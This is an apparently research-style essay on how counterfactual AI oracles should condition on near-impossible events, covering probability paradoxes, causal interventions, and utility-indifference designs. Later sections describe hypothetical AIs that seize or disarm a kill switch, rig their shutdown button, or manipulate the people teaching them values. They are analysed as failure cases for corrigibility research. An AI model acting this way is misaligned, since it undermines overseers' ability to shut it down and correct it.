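2. **Wedges.** Suppose instead that the point's longitude is within a tenth of a degree of one of the two meridians, then within a hundredth, and so on. Lines of longitude meet at the poles, so each wedge is widest at the equator and narrows to nothing at the poles. Its width is proportional to the cosine of the latitude, which makes it half as wide at 60 degrees as at the equator. The share of its area within 30 degrees of the equator is (sin 30° − sin(−30°)) / (sin 90° − sin(−90°)), which is 1/2.

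The bands and the wedges shrink to the same circle, and every step uses the ordinary ratio formula, yet the answers differ.

The problem also arises without spheres. *The Borel-Kolmogorov paradox is your paradox too* (Meehan and Zhang, 2020) describes two projectiles that bounce off obstacles. Their speeds afterwards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 metre per second. Given that the two speeds are equal, how likely are they to be above half a metre per second? If "equal" is the limit of a small difference between the speeds, the answer is 1/2. If it is the limit of a ratio close to 1, the answer is 3/4, because two fast projectiles can differ by more than two slow ones and still have a ratio close to 1. If the projectiles have the same mass and "equal" is the limit of a small difference in kinetic energy, the probability falls very slowly towards 0 as the allowed difference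 shrinks, because slow projectiles all have nearly the same energy.

Meehan and Zhang add that a suitable change of units can produce any answer. A theorem in *Towards Machine Wald* (2015) also suggests that the paradox arises in such problems generally, not just in a few contrived examples.

### Conditioning on a member of a family

Kolmogorov discussed the sphere in the 1933 book that gave probability theory its standard axioms. According to *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018), he concluded that it makes no sense to condition on an isolated event of probability zero. The circle has a distribution only as one member of a family of circles that together cover the sphere. Conditional probability then depends on the event A, the condition E, and the family that E belongs to.

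Easwaran explains why the family matters. Suppose that someone gives a probability of 1/3 that the point is within 30 degrees of the equator, whichever circle of longitude it lies on. The point is certain to lie on one of these circles, so she should also answer 1/3 before she knows which one. But that zone covers half the globe, so the right answer is 1/2. For the family of circles of longitude, only the wedge answer averages out correctly. If the same circle is instead treated as the equator for a different pair of poles, it belongs to a family of circles of latitude, and the uniform answer averages out correctly.

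Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, whom Easwaran quotes, find this unacceptable because a statistician who learns that E has happened must draw some conclusion from it, and nobody has told her about a family. Easwaran replies that evidence always comes from a range of possible results, and that ignoring the range causes mistakes even in simple cases. Suppose two of three prisoners will be executed. Prisoner 3 asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die, and the guard names prisoner 1. Prisoner 3's chance of survival is still 1/3 if the guard was equally likely to name either man in the case where both will die. Prisoner 3 mistakenly thinks it has risen to 1/2 because he ignores the range of answers the guard might have given.

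This is a good reply where there is a guard or an experiment. But the investor only supposes her condition, so no experiment determines the family, and she has to specify it in her question.

Others object that the answer should not depend on how someone describes the event. Rescorla (2015), in *Some epistemological ramifications of the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox*, defends Kolmogorov by arguing that how a person represents a thing can reasonably affect the probabilities she assigns. For example, someone who doesn't know that the morning star and the evening star are both Venus might have different beliefs about them. Easwaran is not convinced, because the two answers for the circle remain even when everyone knows it is the same circle. A capable oracle would presumably know this too, so ignorance can't explain why its answers differ.

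Even with a fixed family, Kolmogorov's theory determines conditional probabilities only up to events of probability zero, as *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (Trésor and Lukashchuk, 2025) points out. A single circle is such an event, so someone could change the answer for the Greenwich circle to anything without changing the average over all the circles. But a query to an oracle is about one particular condition, so the theory leaves its answer open. Borel had asked for something stronger, a description of the measurement realistic enough to divide the possibilities into events of positive probability. Thin wedges meet that demand, and their limit gives the Greenwich circle a definite answer.

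### Choosing an approach

In *The lion in the attic*, Bungert and Wacker (2020) propose approaching the condition through bands of constant width unless the user is asking about a particular variable. The answer then depends only on the original probabilities and the geometry of the space, but someone still has to choose that geometry. For the projectiles, graphing the two speeds gives different bands from graphing the two energies.

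Trésor and Lukashchuk would have the user state a measure of distance along with her prior, and they simulated what happens when she chooses the wrong one. They drew an object's orientation at random and kept only the trials in which its compass direction was almost exactly a given value. The instrument that selected the trials measured error as an angle in space in one version and as a difference between dial readings in the other. Two analysts, each assuming a different one of these distances, then used a noisy sensor to estimate how steeply the object was tilted. Over 2,000 trials at each noise level, the 90% intervals were reliable for the analyst whose distance matched the instrument. The other analyst's intervals could be unreliable, and the two disagreed more as the sensor became noisier.

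Sometimes the physical process gives a reason to prefer one limit over another. Meehan and Zhang take an example from Kac and Slepian (1959), in which a particle moves randomly back and forth. Given that the particle is at point *a* at time 0, how likely is it to be moving forwards at more than half a metre per second? If "at *a*" is the limit of being near *a* at exactly time 0, the answer is about 31%. If it is the limit of passing through *a* at some moment shortly before time 0, the answer is well over 40%, because a fast particle is more likely to pass through a given point in a short time. Someone who watched the particle for years and noted its velocity each time it passed through *a* would find the higher figure.

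An oracle's users face the same choice. A flood forecaster might ask how fast a river would be rising if it stood at exactly three metres. She could mean at noon tomorrow, or whenever it next passes the three-metre mark. These are different questions, so a careful oracle would ask which one she meant. *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms* (2026) observes that there is a natural way to approach a given value of a variable, through ranges of values around it, but no natural way to approach an arbitrary event of probability zero.

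There is no natural way to approach the condition "a world with no powerful AI systems" as a limit. The oracle could suppose that such systems do an ever smaller share of the world's work, which might suggest a treaty that restricts them. It could also suppose that the best system is less and less capable, which might suggest that research stalled decades ago. The forecast depends on this choice, so users have to specify the approach as well as the event. This is an extra burden, but it forces them to say what kind of world they have in mind.

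### Infinitesimal probabilities

The oracle needs only a single measure if it can give E an infinitesimal probability, which is positive but smaller than every positive real number. In Halpern's version, probabilities add up as usual, and every finite result has a standard part, which is the nearest real number. P(E) is no longer zero, so the ratio formula works. The erasure reward also works, because a better answer has a higher expected reward, though only by an infinitesimal amount.

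Ratios now do the work that relative speeds did before. Let ε be an infinitesimal in the running example:

- If q = ε and b = ε², the odds of B to N are about ε/2. Their standard part is 0, so the oracle answers 100.
- If q = ε and b = 2ε, the odds are almost exactly 1, and it answers 50.
- If q = ε² and b = ε, the odds are about 1/(2ε), which is larger than any real number, and it answers 0.

In this notation, a lower tier behaves like a measure multiplied by an infinitesimal.

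Brickhill and Horsten build infinitesimal probabilities out of finite samples. For a fair lottery with one ticket for every whole number from 1 upwards, a simple version of the construction uses the first n tickets as samples. Exactly half the tickets in a sample are odd-numbered when n is even, but slightly more than half are when n is odd (5/9 when n is 9, for example). Whether an odd-numbered ticket wins with probability exactly 1/2, or infinitesimally more, therefore depends on which samples count. An ultrafilter is a mathematical rule that settles all such questions at once, but there are many ultrafilters, and they give different probabilities.

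Pruss objects that there is no rational reason to choose one infinitesimal over another. *Internality, transfer, and infinitesimal modeling of infinite processes* (2020) reports his theorems that for any probability measure of this kind, uncountably many others lead to the same preferences between decisions. Rescaling the infinitesimal part of every probability, for example by doubling it, gives such measures.

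The same work replies that Pruss's alternatives are "external", meaning roughly that they fall outside the class of functions to which the rules of ordinary mathematics carry over. It models a spinner as having an infinite whole number of equally likely positions. If that number is H, each position must have probability 1/H. *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes* (2025) likewise dismisses the rescaled measures as irrelevant to this kind of modelling.

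*More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* raises a different problem, that moving a set of outcomes can change its probability. Suppose someone marks a point on the rim of a spinner, then another point one radian further round, and so on for ever. No two marks coincide, because the number of radians in a full turn, 2π, is irrational. Turning the whole pattern forward by one radian moves each mark onto the next, leaving the old pattern without its first point. If every point has a positive probability, the turned pattern must be less probable than the original, even though it has the same shape.

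The rescaling that Pruss describes is harmless for an oracle. If every infinitesimal doubles, q and b both double, and the odds of B to N keep the same standard part. Changing b from ε² to 2ε is damaging. The standard part of every unconditional probability stays the same, so the oracle's everyday forecasts do not visibly change, but its answer given E drops from 100 to 50. The reply about the spinner does not help here, because it fixes the probability of each position by treating all the positions alike, and a lucky run of coins and an intruder have no such symmetry.

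## The view that the event should be imposed, not observed

Popper functions, tiers and limits all require someone to decide how the oracle should explain the condition. The oracle can instead leave the condition unexplained. When the investor asks what the share price would be if nobody read the answer, the oracle can treat the erasure as imposed on the world from outside and work out only what would follow from it. This is an intervention, and its supporters think it is what people are asking for when they pose a counterfactual query.

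### Setting a variable by hand

The oracle needs a causal graph to calculate the effects of an intervention. This is a diagram with arrows to each variable from its direct causes, along with a rule for how those causes determine each variable. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, by Koen Holtman, introduces such graphs with a game in which a player throws two dice and adds the numbers, so arrows run from both dice to the score. If someone observes a score of 12, both dice must have landed on six, but if someone just writes 12 on the score sheet, the dice could show anything.

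The graph for the running example has four variables: whether there is an intruder (B), whether the hundred coins all land heads (C), whether the device erases the answer (E), and the share price (F). B and C are the causes of E, and B and E are the causes of F. The probability of any combination is then a product of four factors:

P(B) × P(C) × P(E given B and C) × P(F given B and E).

Conditioning on E keeps all four factors, and the third turns an erasure into evidence about its causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose book *Causality* is the standard work on the subject, writes do(E) for an intervention that makes E happen. The oracle deletes the third factor, which removes the arrows into E, and sets E to true in the fourth. The intruder keeps his prior of 10^-12, so

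E(F given do(E)) = (1 − 10^-12) × 100 + 10^-12 × 0 = 99.9999999999.

The coins can affect the share price only through E, so their probability, q, no longer matters.

| q | Answer if the oracle observes E | Answer if the oracle imposes E |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-5 | 99.999995 | 99.9999999999 |
| 10^-12 | about 67 | 99.9999999999 |
| 2^-100 | about 0 | 99.9999999999 |
| 0 | exactly 0 | 99.9999999999 |

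Leitgeb's theory gave the same number when the oracle averaged over objective chances. But that method failed if a break-in tomorrow was still a matter of chance. An intervention gives the right answer in that case too, because it removes the arrow from the intruder to the erasure whether or not he has arrived yet.

The designer also doesn't have to identify the bizarre hypotheses. The second intruder, whom she overlooked when she arranged the tiers, keeps the prior of 10^-20 and does no harm. The oracle carries its present beliefs into the supposed world, which the tiers could not guarantee. If weak evidence has raised the intruder's probability to 1%, the oracle answers 99. If someone has just predicted 133 coin tosses correctly by email, it answers practically 0.

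### Two copies of the world

The erasure reward also has to change, since it is zero for every answer when E never happens. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents the counterfactual oracle as a twin network, a type of graph from Balke and Pearl (1994) that contains two copies of the world. People read the answer only in the actual copy, and the oracle's reward depends entirely on what happens in the counterfactual copy.

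The two copies have the same background. Holtman compares the ordinary dice game with one in which the red die has a six on every side. The second game gives a higher score with probability 5/6, because the green die lands the same way in both games and an ordinary red die shows less than six with that probability. For the investor, the shared background includes whether there is an intruder and how well the company's products are selling.

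The reward is S(F*, o), where F* is the share price in the copy where nobody reads the answer, o is the answer, and S is a proper scoring rule as before. The probability of an erasure does not appear in this formula, so a better answer has a higher expected reward even when q is zero. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the oracle has no incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies, because nothing the answer does in the actual world affects the reward. However, nobody can look up F*. After a real erasure, an automatic system could wait a year and check the answer, but without an erasure the score has to come from a model.

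### An erasure that never happens

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes how an oracle might work with such a model:

1. The oracle learns from its records how the world responds to the text it displays on a screen.
2. It uses what it has learned to build a planning world, in which people always see a blank screen.
3. It finds the answer that best predicts what will happen in the planning world.
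4. It displays this answer to people in the real world.

Nobody ever loses an answer, so even a health agency that could not spare one warning in a thousand could use this oracle.

The first step is difficult because the oracle has to predict how people would respond to a blank screen, but its records contain no blank screens. Holtman points out that real random erasures, as in the original oracle design, solve this problem, and interprets them as exploration, in which a system tries an action to learn from it.

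Holtman also suggests using evidence that is easier to obtain, from occasions when people received an answer to a different question. If the investor asked yesterday about next month's rainfall, she learned no more about the share price from the answer than she would have from a blank screen, so the oracle can learn from what she did next. This works only if the questions are unrelated, since a forecast for a rival company might also move the price.

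If people can read and edit the planning world, they can change more than the screen. Holtman's examples include adding a barrier around an AI's hardware and giving the people in the planning world powerful allies so that an AI is less willing to start a fight with them. A designer could also blank the screens of all ten investment firms that forecast the same share price. With real erasures, the firms had to agree on a shared random event to avoid a joint probability of 10^-30. In a planning world, one designer can make all ten changes, though she still has to know about all ten oracles.

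### Lewis's small miracles

The philosopher David Lewis developed a similar idea without graphs. Williams (2007), in *Chances, Counterfactuals, and Similarity*, explains and criticises his theory. On Lewis's view, "if A were true, C would be true" holds when C is true in all the closest possible worlds where A is true. Lewis judges how close a world is to ours by three main criteria, in order of importance:

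1. It should avoid large, widespread violations of the laws of nature.
2. It should match our world exactly over as much of space and time as possible.
3. It should avoid even small, local violations of the laws.

Suppose there is actually no intruder. A world in which an intruder erases the answer would have to differ from ours for some time beforehand, perhaps months. Another world could match ours until the last moment, when a small miracle flips a bit in the erasure device. The second world is closer to ours, because a longer exact match matters more than avoiding a small miracle. In that world, the share price is 100, as it would be after an intervention.

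This ranking gives wrong answers if the laws of nature involve chance. After any event, there is a tiny chance that particles will immediately rearrange themselves so that everything continues exactly as it did in our world. Such a world breaks no laws and matches ours almost everywhere, so it counts as very close. Williams gives the example of someone who walks along a cliff one day and plays football the next. The ranking implies that if he had thrown himself off the cliff, he would still have played football the next day.

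Lewis responded that such a world contains a quasi-miracle, an event that is lawful but improbable and in which the chance outcomes seem to conspire to produce a pattern. He proposed that quasi-miracles make a world less similar to ours. John Hawthorne raised four objections to this, of which Williams thinks Lewis can fully answer only one. Two of the others matter here:

- **Many coins.** Suppose there are so many coins that, if someone tossed each of them a million times, at least one would probably land heads every time. For any particular coin, a million heads would be a quasi-miracle, so Lewis's theory implies that this coin would not do it. As in Hájek's lottery argument against Leitgeb, it follows that no coin would, which is wrong.
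- **The monkey.** Suppose a monkey's brain happens to be in a state that gives it a 20% chance of typing a readable dissertation if it starts to type. Each exact way of typing the dissertation is both improbable and remarkable. The theory therefore implies that the monkey would type junk, when there is a one in five chance that it would not.

Williams suggests that Lewis could handle the monkey case by counting an event as remarkable only if a fully informed person would find it surprising. The drawback is that the definition of a counterfactual would then depend on another counterfactual. Williams concludes that Lewis's account has serious problems and proposes an alternative based on how typical a world's events are.

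The suggestion about surprise would also cause trouble for an oracle. Suppose the investor asks what would happen if the hundred coins all landed heads. A fully informed person would be astonished if the coins were fair, but not if an intruder had rigged them. If a hundred heads counts as a large quasi-miracle, avoiding it matters more than matching the past, so the closest world is one with an intruder. If it counts as a small one, matching the past matters more and the coins are fair. It is not clear which is right, and when Williams restates the ranking, he lists small quasi-miracles alongside small miracles with a question mark.

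The do-operator avoids these problems because it does not look for the closest world. It gives every outcome after E its ordinary probability, so the monkey has a 20% chance of producing a dissertation. It also takes the direction of causation from the arrows already drawn in the causal graph, whereas Lewis hoped to derive it from his ranking. Elga argues in *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence* that this derivation often fails. When a process is thermodynamically irreversible, Lewis's ranking may not imply that later events depend on earlier ones rather than the reverse.

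### What the graph must contain

As Everitt and colleagues note, a causal diagram is accurate only if it gets the causal relationships right. Holtman distinguishes between using a graph as a theory and using it as a specification. If two dice both land on one and the player records a score of 12, the graph is wrong if it is a theory of the game, but the player has made a mistake if it is a specification. Holtman uses graphs to specify how an AI should work, so the planning world is allowed to differ from the real one. But the investor will use the result as a forecast, so she needs the graph to be true apart from the erasure.

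The graph also needs a variable for E that is separate from E's causes and effects. The designer of an erasure device knows which variable to set, but a neural network trained on text has no labelled variable for "nobody reads this answer". Unless the designer can find one inside the network, she has to describe the condition in words, and the network will probably treat her description as evidence.

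### Conditions that have left traces

If we impose an event, we don't have to explain how it came about, but we may still have to explain its effects. In Stuart Armstrong's example from *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?*, a juror has to decide whether RM killed Tybalt C. A journalist giving evidence blurts out that RM was in a street brawl with the Capulet gang. The judge says that RM's conviction for the brawl is spent, and tells the jury to act as if he had not been involved.

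If the juror sets "RM was in the brawl" to false and cuts it off from its causes, she still has to explain why a journalist mentioned a brawl that RM was not in, and why the judge told the jury to ignore it. The best explanation may be a conspiracy to frame RM, which would also suggest that he is innocent. But the judge clearly did not mean for her to acquit RM because of an imaginary conspiracy.

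The same thing can happen to the investor. Suppose that a day after people read a forecast, she asks what the share price would be if nobody had read it. The server's records show thousands of readers. With no readers, a fault would produce such records with probability 10^-15, say, while the intruder would forge them half the time. If the oracle sets "nobody read it" by hand and then treats the records as evidence, the odds of an intruder are

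(10^-12 × 1/2) / 10^-15 = 500 to 1,

and it forecasts a price of about 0.2. Bizarre hypotheses dominate again, this time because they explain the effects of the condition.

A twin network solves this problem. The oracle uses the records to learn about the actual copy of the world, where people read the forecast and the records are unsurprising. In the other copy nobody read it, so the records show no readers and the forecast returns to almost 100. Likewise, the juror heard the journalist in the actual copy, but in the copy without RM's involvement the journalist had nothing to mention. The original erasure query does not need this correction, because the oracle answers before the device can erase anything.

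The direction of the causal arrows can still change the answer. In another version of Armstrong's example, RM has a Montague gang tattoo, and everyone in that gang took part in the brawl. If he fought because he was a member, removing him from the brawl leaves him in the gang. If the brawl was an initiation ceremony, he became a member by fighting, so removing him from the brawl also removes him from the gang. The juror might think better of him in the second case, although she has seen the same evidence in both.

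Armstrong also considers a juror who is RM's close friend, saw the brawl and has discussed it with him at length. To suppose that RM was not there, she would have to set aside much of her own experience. Armstrong suggests that she reason like a typical juror who knew none of this. Similarly, most people can easily imagine that dinosaurs died out 55 million years ago, but a palaeontologist would struggle to, because her whole career is evidence that they died out 66 million years ago.

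An oracle asked to suppose a world with no powerful AI systems is in the palaeontologist's position. It is presumably such a system itself, and much of what it knows about the economy reflects the influence of others. It could fall back on a simpler model, but Armstrong thinks the choice of model depends on why somebody asked the question. A commenter replied that most of the difficulty is in getting a program to find the model that common sense would suggest. Another proposed giving a separate agent only an approved list of observations. An AI can be restricted in this way, unlike a juror, but somebody still has to write the list.

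### People in the imposed world

An intervention on E changes what the oracle believes about the cause of the erasure, but not what people in the supposed world believe about it. People may therefore still behave oddly after a near-impossible event, which is Christiano's second problem. In the earlier example of the alarmed staff, the oracle answers 70 whether it observes the erasure or imposes it.

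In the short post *humans get different counterfactuals*, Armstrong describes two ways in which people might react when a very unlikely failure stops an AI from starting. They might decide that all their models of the world are wrong and behave wildly, or they might just switch the AI on again. His solution is to add a more common failure that looks the same:

1. The start signal first passes through a gate, Y, that blocks it 1% of the time.
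2. It then passes through a second gate, X, that blocks it with a tiny probability ε.
3. People cannot tell which gate blocked the signal. The AI can, and it makes its decisions by supposing that X did.

When the signal fails, people assign a probability of about 1 − 100ε to Y having blocked it. They have also had reason to plan for such failures, since one start in a hundred fails.

If a routine fault hid one in every hundred of the oracle's answers and left the same blank screen as the erasure device, the staff would stay calm when they saw one. An oracle that imposed an erasure would then answer almost exactly 100. But users would lose 1% of their answers, and avoiding such losses was a main attraction of imposing the event. A designer who accepts these losses could score the oracle whenever the fault hides an answer, as with real erasures triggered by a random coin, and would not need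 the rarer event.

Holtman's suggestion about unrelated questions might unintentionally help here. A model that learns from people who asked about rainfall would predict how people behave when they have no reason to be alarmed. That would be a poor forecast of how staff would react to a real run of a hundred heads, but it is closer to what the investor wants to know.

### Questions about causes

Interventions are no use to a security team investigating an erasure, because imposing the erasure leaves the probability of an intruder at 10^-12. A flood forecaster has the same problem when she asks how much rain must have fallen if the river stood at three metres, since she can't learn anything about the rain by raising the river by hand.

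In other questions, the effects of the event depend on what caused it. Suppose a user asks what would happen if the major powers signed a treaty banning powerful AI systems. If the oracle imposes the signatures on today's world, the governments have signed a treaty they do not want and might abandon it within a week. The user is probably imagining a world where something changed the governments' minds first, so she wants the oracle to revise some of the causes and leave the rest alone.

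Lucas and Kemp (2015) proposed a model of human reasoning that allows for such partial revision. Rehder, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, explain it with an example in which cooking bacon can set off a smoke detector, which can annoy the neighbours. All the uncertainty is in background variables, such as whether a draught carries the smoke away or whether a roommate is smoking. Once these are fixed, everything else follows. The model works in three steps:

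1. **Learn from what happened.** Before any observation, the probability that someone is cooking bacon is 0.5. Suppose that someone did cook bacon, the detector went off and the neighbours were annoyed. The probability of bacon is now 1, and the probabilities of the other background variables change too.
2. **Move part of the way back.** A number s between 0 and 1, called stability, sets how far the background keeps its actual values. Each new probability is s times the updated one plus (1 − s) times the original. If s is 0.5, the probability of bacon is 0.75.
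3. **Suppose the condition.** If the condition is that the detector stayed silent, and the model treats this as an observation, the probability of bacon falls to 0.389. If someone instead disabled the detector by hand, it would stay at 0.75.

When s is 1, the model keeps everything the reasoner has learned about the background. When s is 0, the model does not use what actually happened, and it gives bacon a probability of 0.25 if the detector stayed silent.

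Partial revision might suit the treaty question, because the oracle could treat the signatures as evidence that governments had changed their minds while keeping much of the rest of the world as it is. But partial revision does not prevent domination. Suppose an inspection has established that yesterday's coins did not all land heads and that there was no intruder. If the investor asks about an erasure yesterday, step 2 gives the coins a probability of (1 − s) × 2^-100 and the intruder (1 − s) × 10^-12. If the oracle then treats the erasure as an observation, the factor (1 − s) cancels and the answer is about 0 for any s below 1. If s is exactly 1, both probabilities are zero and there is no answer. Either way, the oracle still has to impose the erasure in step 3.

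Rehder and colleagues tested the model on 47 undergraduates at New York University. The students learned about four hormones in mice. Hormone A usually causes B, and either B or C can cause D. They had to answer 11 questions about these relationships correctly before continuing. Each student then made 56 judgements. Of these, 23 were about mice in general, such as how likely a mouse without B is to have A. Another 22 were counterfactuals about five particular mice, such as how likely it is that Harold would have had A if B had been absent. The other 11 were about whether D was present or absent because of another hormone.

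The researchers fitted four models to each student's judgements. In two new ones, people imagine a limited number of possibilities, starting from the actual situation. Another was a baseline that ignores the actual mouse.

| Model | Average correlation with a student's judgements | Share of students it fitted best |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas and Kemp | 0.676 | 39.6% |
| New model that samples background variables | 0.675 | 29.2% |
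| New model that samples whole situations | 0.612 | 10.4% |
| Baseline | 0.566 | 20.8% |

Most students took the actual mouse into account, but not very much. The median stability was 0.264, so a typical student gave what had happened about a quarter of the weight and general expectations the rest. Stability varied widely, with a few students above 0.75 and others close to zero. For the counterfactual questions, the two best models correlated at about 0.95 with the students' average answers, but only 0.64 with individual students' answers.

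The models also made consistent mistakes. When a mouse lacked B and the question was whether it would have had D without C, both of the best models allowed a substantial chance that B would have been present. The students seemed to assume that B would still be absent, as it would be under an intervention on C in a twin network, perhaps because they saw no connection between B and C.

The experiment covered only questions about what would be likely if someone had observed that a hormone was absent, not if someone had removed it, so it can't show how often people who ask "what if" have an intervention in mind. But the differences between the students suggest that no single value of s would suit every user, even for a simple question about a mouse. Someone who asks an oracle to suppose a treaty, or a world with no powerful AI systems, may need to say which facts the oracle should keep.

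## The view that the AI's goal should change, not its beliefs

The proposals so far all adjust what the oracle believes once it supposes the condition. Stuart Armstrong instead proposes changing its goal and leaving its beliefs alone. An AI can know that an event will almost never happen and still choose its actions as if the event were certain, provided that those actions affect its score only if the event happens. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) uses the term "effective disbelief" for behaving as if some event could never happen. An erasure oracle should behave as if no one could ever read its answer. Since its beliefs stay true, it can become more intelligent or better informed and still behave this way.

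### Compensation for an explosion

Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010) starts with a person who has a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of misbehaviour. A very intelligent AI that planned to misbehave would first take control of the explosives or the person. If it were indifferent to the explosion, it would have no reason to do so.

A utility function gives each possible world a number, and the AI chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The AI's utility function may be too complicated for the designers to calculate how much it values successful misbehaviour, so they cannot just set the value of destruction equal to that. Armstrong instead adjusts the function based on a random event, such as a quantum measurement, that has a high probability p of triggering the explosives. Given the same history up to the measurement, let U1 be the AI's expected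 utility if the measurement triggers the explosives, and U0 its expected utility if it does not.

- If the measurement does not trigger the explosives, the AI's utility stays as it was.
- If it does, the AI receives an extra U0 − U1.

The expected utility after a trigger is now U1 + U0 − U1 = U0, the same as without one. The overall expected utility is p × U0 + (1 − p) × U0 = U0, so it no longer depends on p.

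Suppose U0 is 50, U1 is 2 and p is 0.999, and the AI could disarm the explosives at a cost of 1. Without compensation, leaving them alone is worth 0.999 × 2 + 0.001 × 50 = 2.048, while disarming them is worth 49. With compensation, leaving them alone is worth 50, so the AI doesn't touch them. Christiano was discussing an AI like this when he described explosives that go off 99.9999% of the time.

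To calculate U0, the AI divides by the probability that the explosives are not triggered. Armstrong warns that if the AI works out in advance that this probability is zero, it has to divide zero by zero, which could cause errors. The method fails at probability zero for the same reason as the ratio formula. To avoid this, he recommends using a quantum measurement, or possibly a coin toss in a chaotic environment, rather than an event that is uncertain only because the AI lacks information.

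*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) applies indifference to AIs that learn their values from people. Without indifference, such an AI would have a motive to manipulate what people teach it.

### A miracle in a noisy gas

In 2015, Armstrong set himself a harder puzzle. The AI must act as if some event X is almost certain, while its designers correctly believe that X is almost impossible. The AI is also much more intelligent than they are and knows everything they know. His solution has three parts:

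1. The designers send a signal along a wire that runs through a noisy gas. It almost always arrives intact, but with a tiny probability the random motion of the molecules erases it and writes a random signal in its place. Armstrong calls this a thermodynamic miracle.
2. A second AI at the far end switches on only if it receives one particular 100-bit code. The designers send that code.
3. The first AI's utility is a constant, C, in every world without a miracle. In worlds with one, it has an ordinary utility function, u.

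If X is the miracle, the expected utility of an action a is

P(not X) × C + P(X) × [expected value of u given X and a].

The first term is the same for every action. In the second term, P(X) is a positive number that the AI cannot change, so the best action is the one with the highest expected u given X, however rare X is. C can be any size, because only the differences between actions matter.

After a miracle, the second AI would receive 100 random bits, which would match the code with probability 2^-100. The first AI therefore prepares for a world in which the second never switches on, although it fully expects the second to switch on. When the code arrives as usual, the first AI's actions matter only in worlds where the gas replaced the code with an identical copy, so it now plans for those worlds and has to reverse its earlier preparations. It knew that this would almost certainly happen,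 but in nearly all the worlds where it backtracks, its utility is C whatever it does. Armstrong calls this a false thermodynamic miracle, because the AI acts as if a miracle has occurred when the signal arrived normally.

Armstrong also sketched a version without the gas. A computer simulates the AI, finds the 100-bit sequence that the AI considers least likely, and sends it, choosing the first in order if there is a tie. The AI has to consider all sequences equally likely, since favouring one would make the computer less likely to send it. But the designers know that this creates a tie, so the sequence will be all zeros. He trusts this version less because the AI might evade the restrictions on its reasoning.

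### The same odds in a different place

The erasure oracle already has a utility function of this kind, where C is 0 and E is the event X. Changing the goal this way therefore gives the investor the same forecast as before, about 0.

P(X) drops out of the comparison between actions, but the possible explanations of X keep their relative weights. With a hundred coins, these are about 8 × 10^-31 for chance and 5 × 10^-13 for the intruder. An answer that is wrong by 100 has a squared error of 10,000, so the oracle compares these expected losses:

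| Answer | Loss if chance erased it | Loss if the intruder erased it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 5 × 10^-9 |
| 0 | 8 × 10^-27 | 0 |

Both losses are tiny, but the loss from answering 100 is about 6 × 10^17 times the loss from answering 0, the same ratio as the odds of B to N. The oracle still believes, correctly, that there is almost certainly no intruder. It answers 0 because its answer affects its reward almost entirely in worlds with an intruder.

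The gas has the same problem if X includes anything that replaces the signal. Suppose there is a prior probability of 10^-12 that a spy would intercept the code and send on an identical copy, and a probability of 10^-20 that the gas overwrites a signal. Once the code arrives, the gas explanation has a weight of 10^-20 × 2^-100, or about 8 × 10^-51. The spy is about 10^38 times more likely, so the AI plans for a world with a spy.

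### What counts as a miracle

Armstrong assumes that the AI cannot cause a miracle or make one more likely, and notes that this may require a specific definition of a miracle. He was concerned about the AI's own influence, but a strict definition could also exclude the spy. For example, the designers could define a miracle as the random motion of gas molecules replacing the signal at a certain place and time. Such a replacement is as likely with a spy as without one, so when the AI plans for a miracle, the spy's probability stays at 10^-12.

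The oracle's designer could similarly reward it only if the hundred coins landed heads by chance, whatever the erasure device did. If the coins are equally likely to do so under N and B, the forecast is 99.9999999999, the same as for an intervention.

Changing the AI's goal has an advantage over conditioning on a description, because a utility function can refer to what happened in the world as well as to what somebody observed. It also has to define only a few coins or a short length of wire, whereas the investor would have to define an ordinary world in full to add N to her question.

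But the definition has to be extremely precise. Suppose it rules out loaded coins and hidden magnets, but there is a 10^-15 chance that the intruder uses a trick the definition doesn't cover. His weight is then 10^-12 × 10^-15 = 10^-27, still more than a thousand times that of a lucky run of heads, and the oracle answers about 0.08. To keep his share below 1%, the chance of such a trick would have to be below about 8 × 10^-21.

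Simulators are harder to exclude because they can move simulated coins or molecules however they like. A definition based only on how the molecules move would count the simulators' interference as a miracle. The designer would have to add that nobody arranged the motion, and would again need a way to express this in terms of the oracle's model of the world.

Training creates another difficulty, because an automatic reward system can respond only to what it detects, and an intruder might forge a record of a hundred heads. A strict definition therefore helps an AI that applies its utility function to its own model of the world, but not one that learns from rewards an intruder can trigger.

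### Rigging the shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, study a version of indifference without the random event. Their agent has a shutdown button. It takes one action, observes whether the button has been pressed, and then takes another. If nothing presses the button, the agent has its normal utility, U_N. Otherwise it has U_S, which rewards shutting down, plus a compensation of

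E(U_N given not pressed) − E(U_S given pressed).

The agent's expected utility is then E(U_N given not pressed) in both cases, so it chooses its first action as if it were certain that the button won't be pressed.

However, the agent's own actions can affect the button. In one example, a coin is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Just watching the coin is worth 5 on average. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. Given that nothing pressed the button, the coin must have landed heads, so the agent values this plan at 10 and builds the arm.

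Benya Fallenstein published a related puzzle in November 2014 and later extended this one to a lottery. The agent buys a ticket and builds a device that presses the button unless the ticket wins. Suppose the agent's normal work is worth 50, the jackpot is worth 1,000, and the chance of winning is one in ten million. Given that the button isn't pressed, the ticket must have won, so the agent values the plan at 1,000. But it will almost certainly lose and be shut down. Yudkowsky calls this an "infinite improbability drive", because the agent acts as if it could make any unlikely event happen by arranging to be shut down if the event doesn't occur.

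Here the agent itself links an unpressed button to a jackpot, in the same way that the intruder in the running example links an erasure to the company's ruin.

Soares and colleagues say this behaviour resembles evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news to learn one had taken. The November 2014 puzzle, from Fallenstein (2014), in *Exploiting EDT*, shows how expensive this can be. An agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who is extremely good at predicting the agent finds out whether there is a scandal. She emails a demand for $100 million in only two cases:

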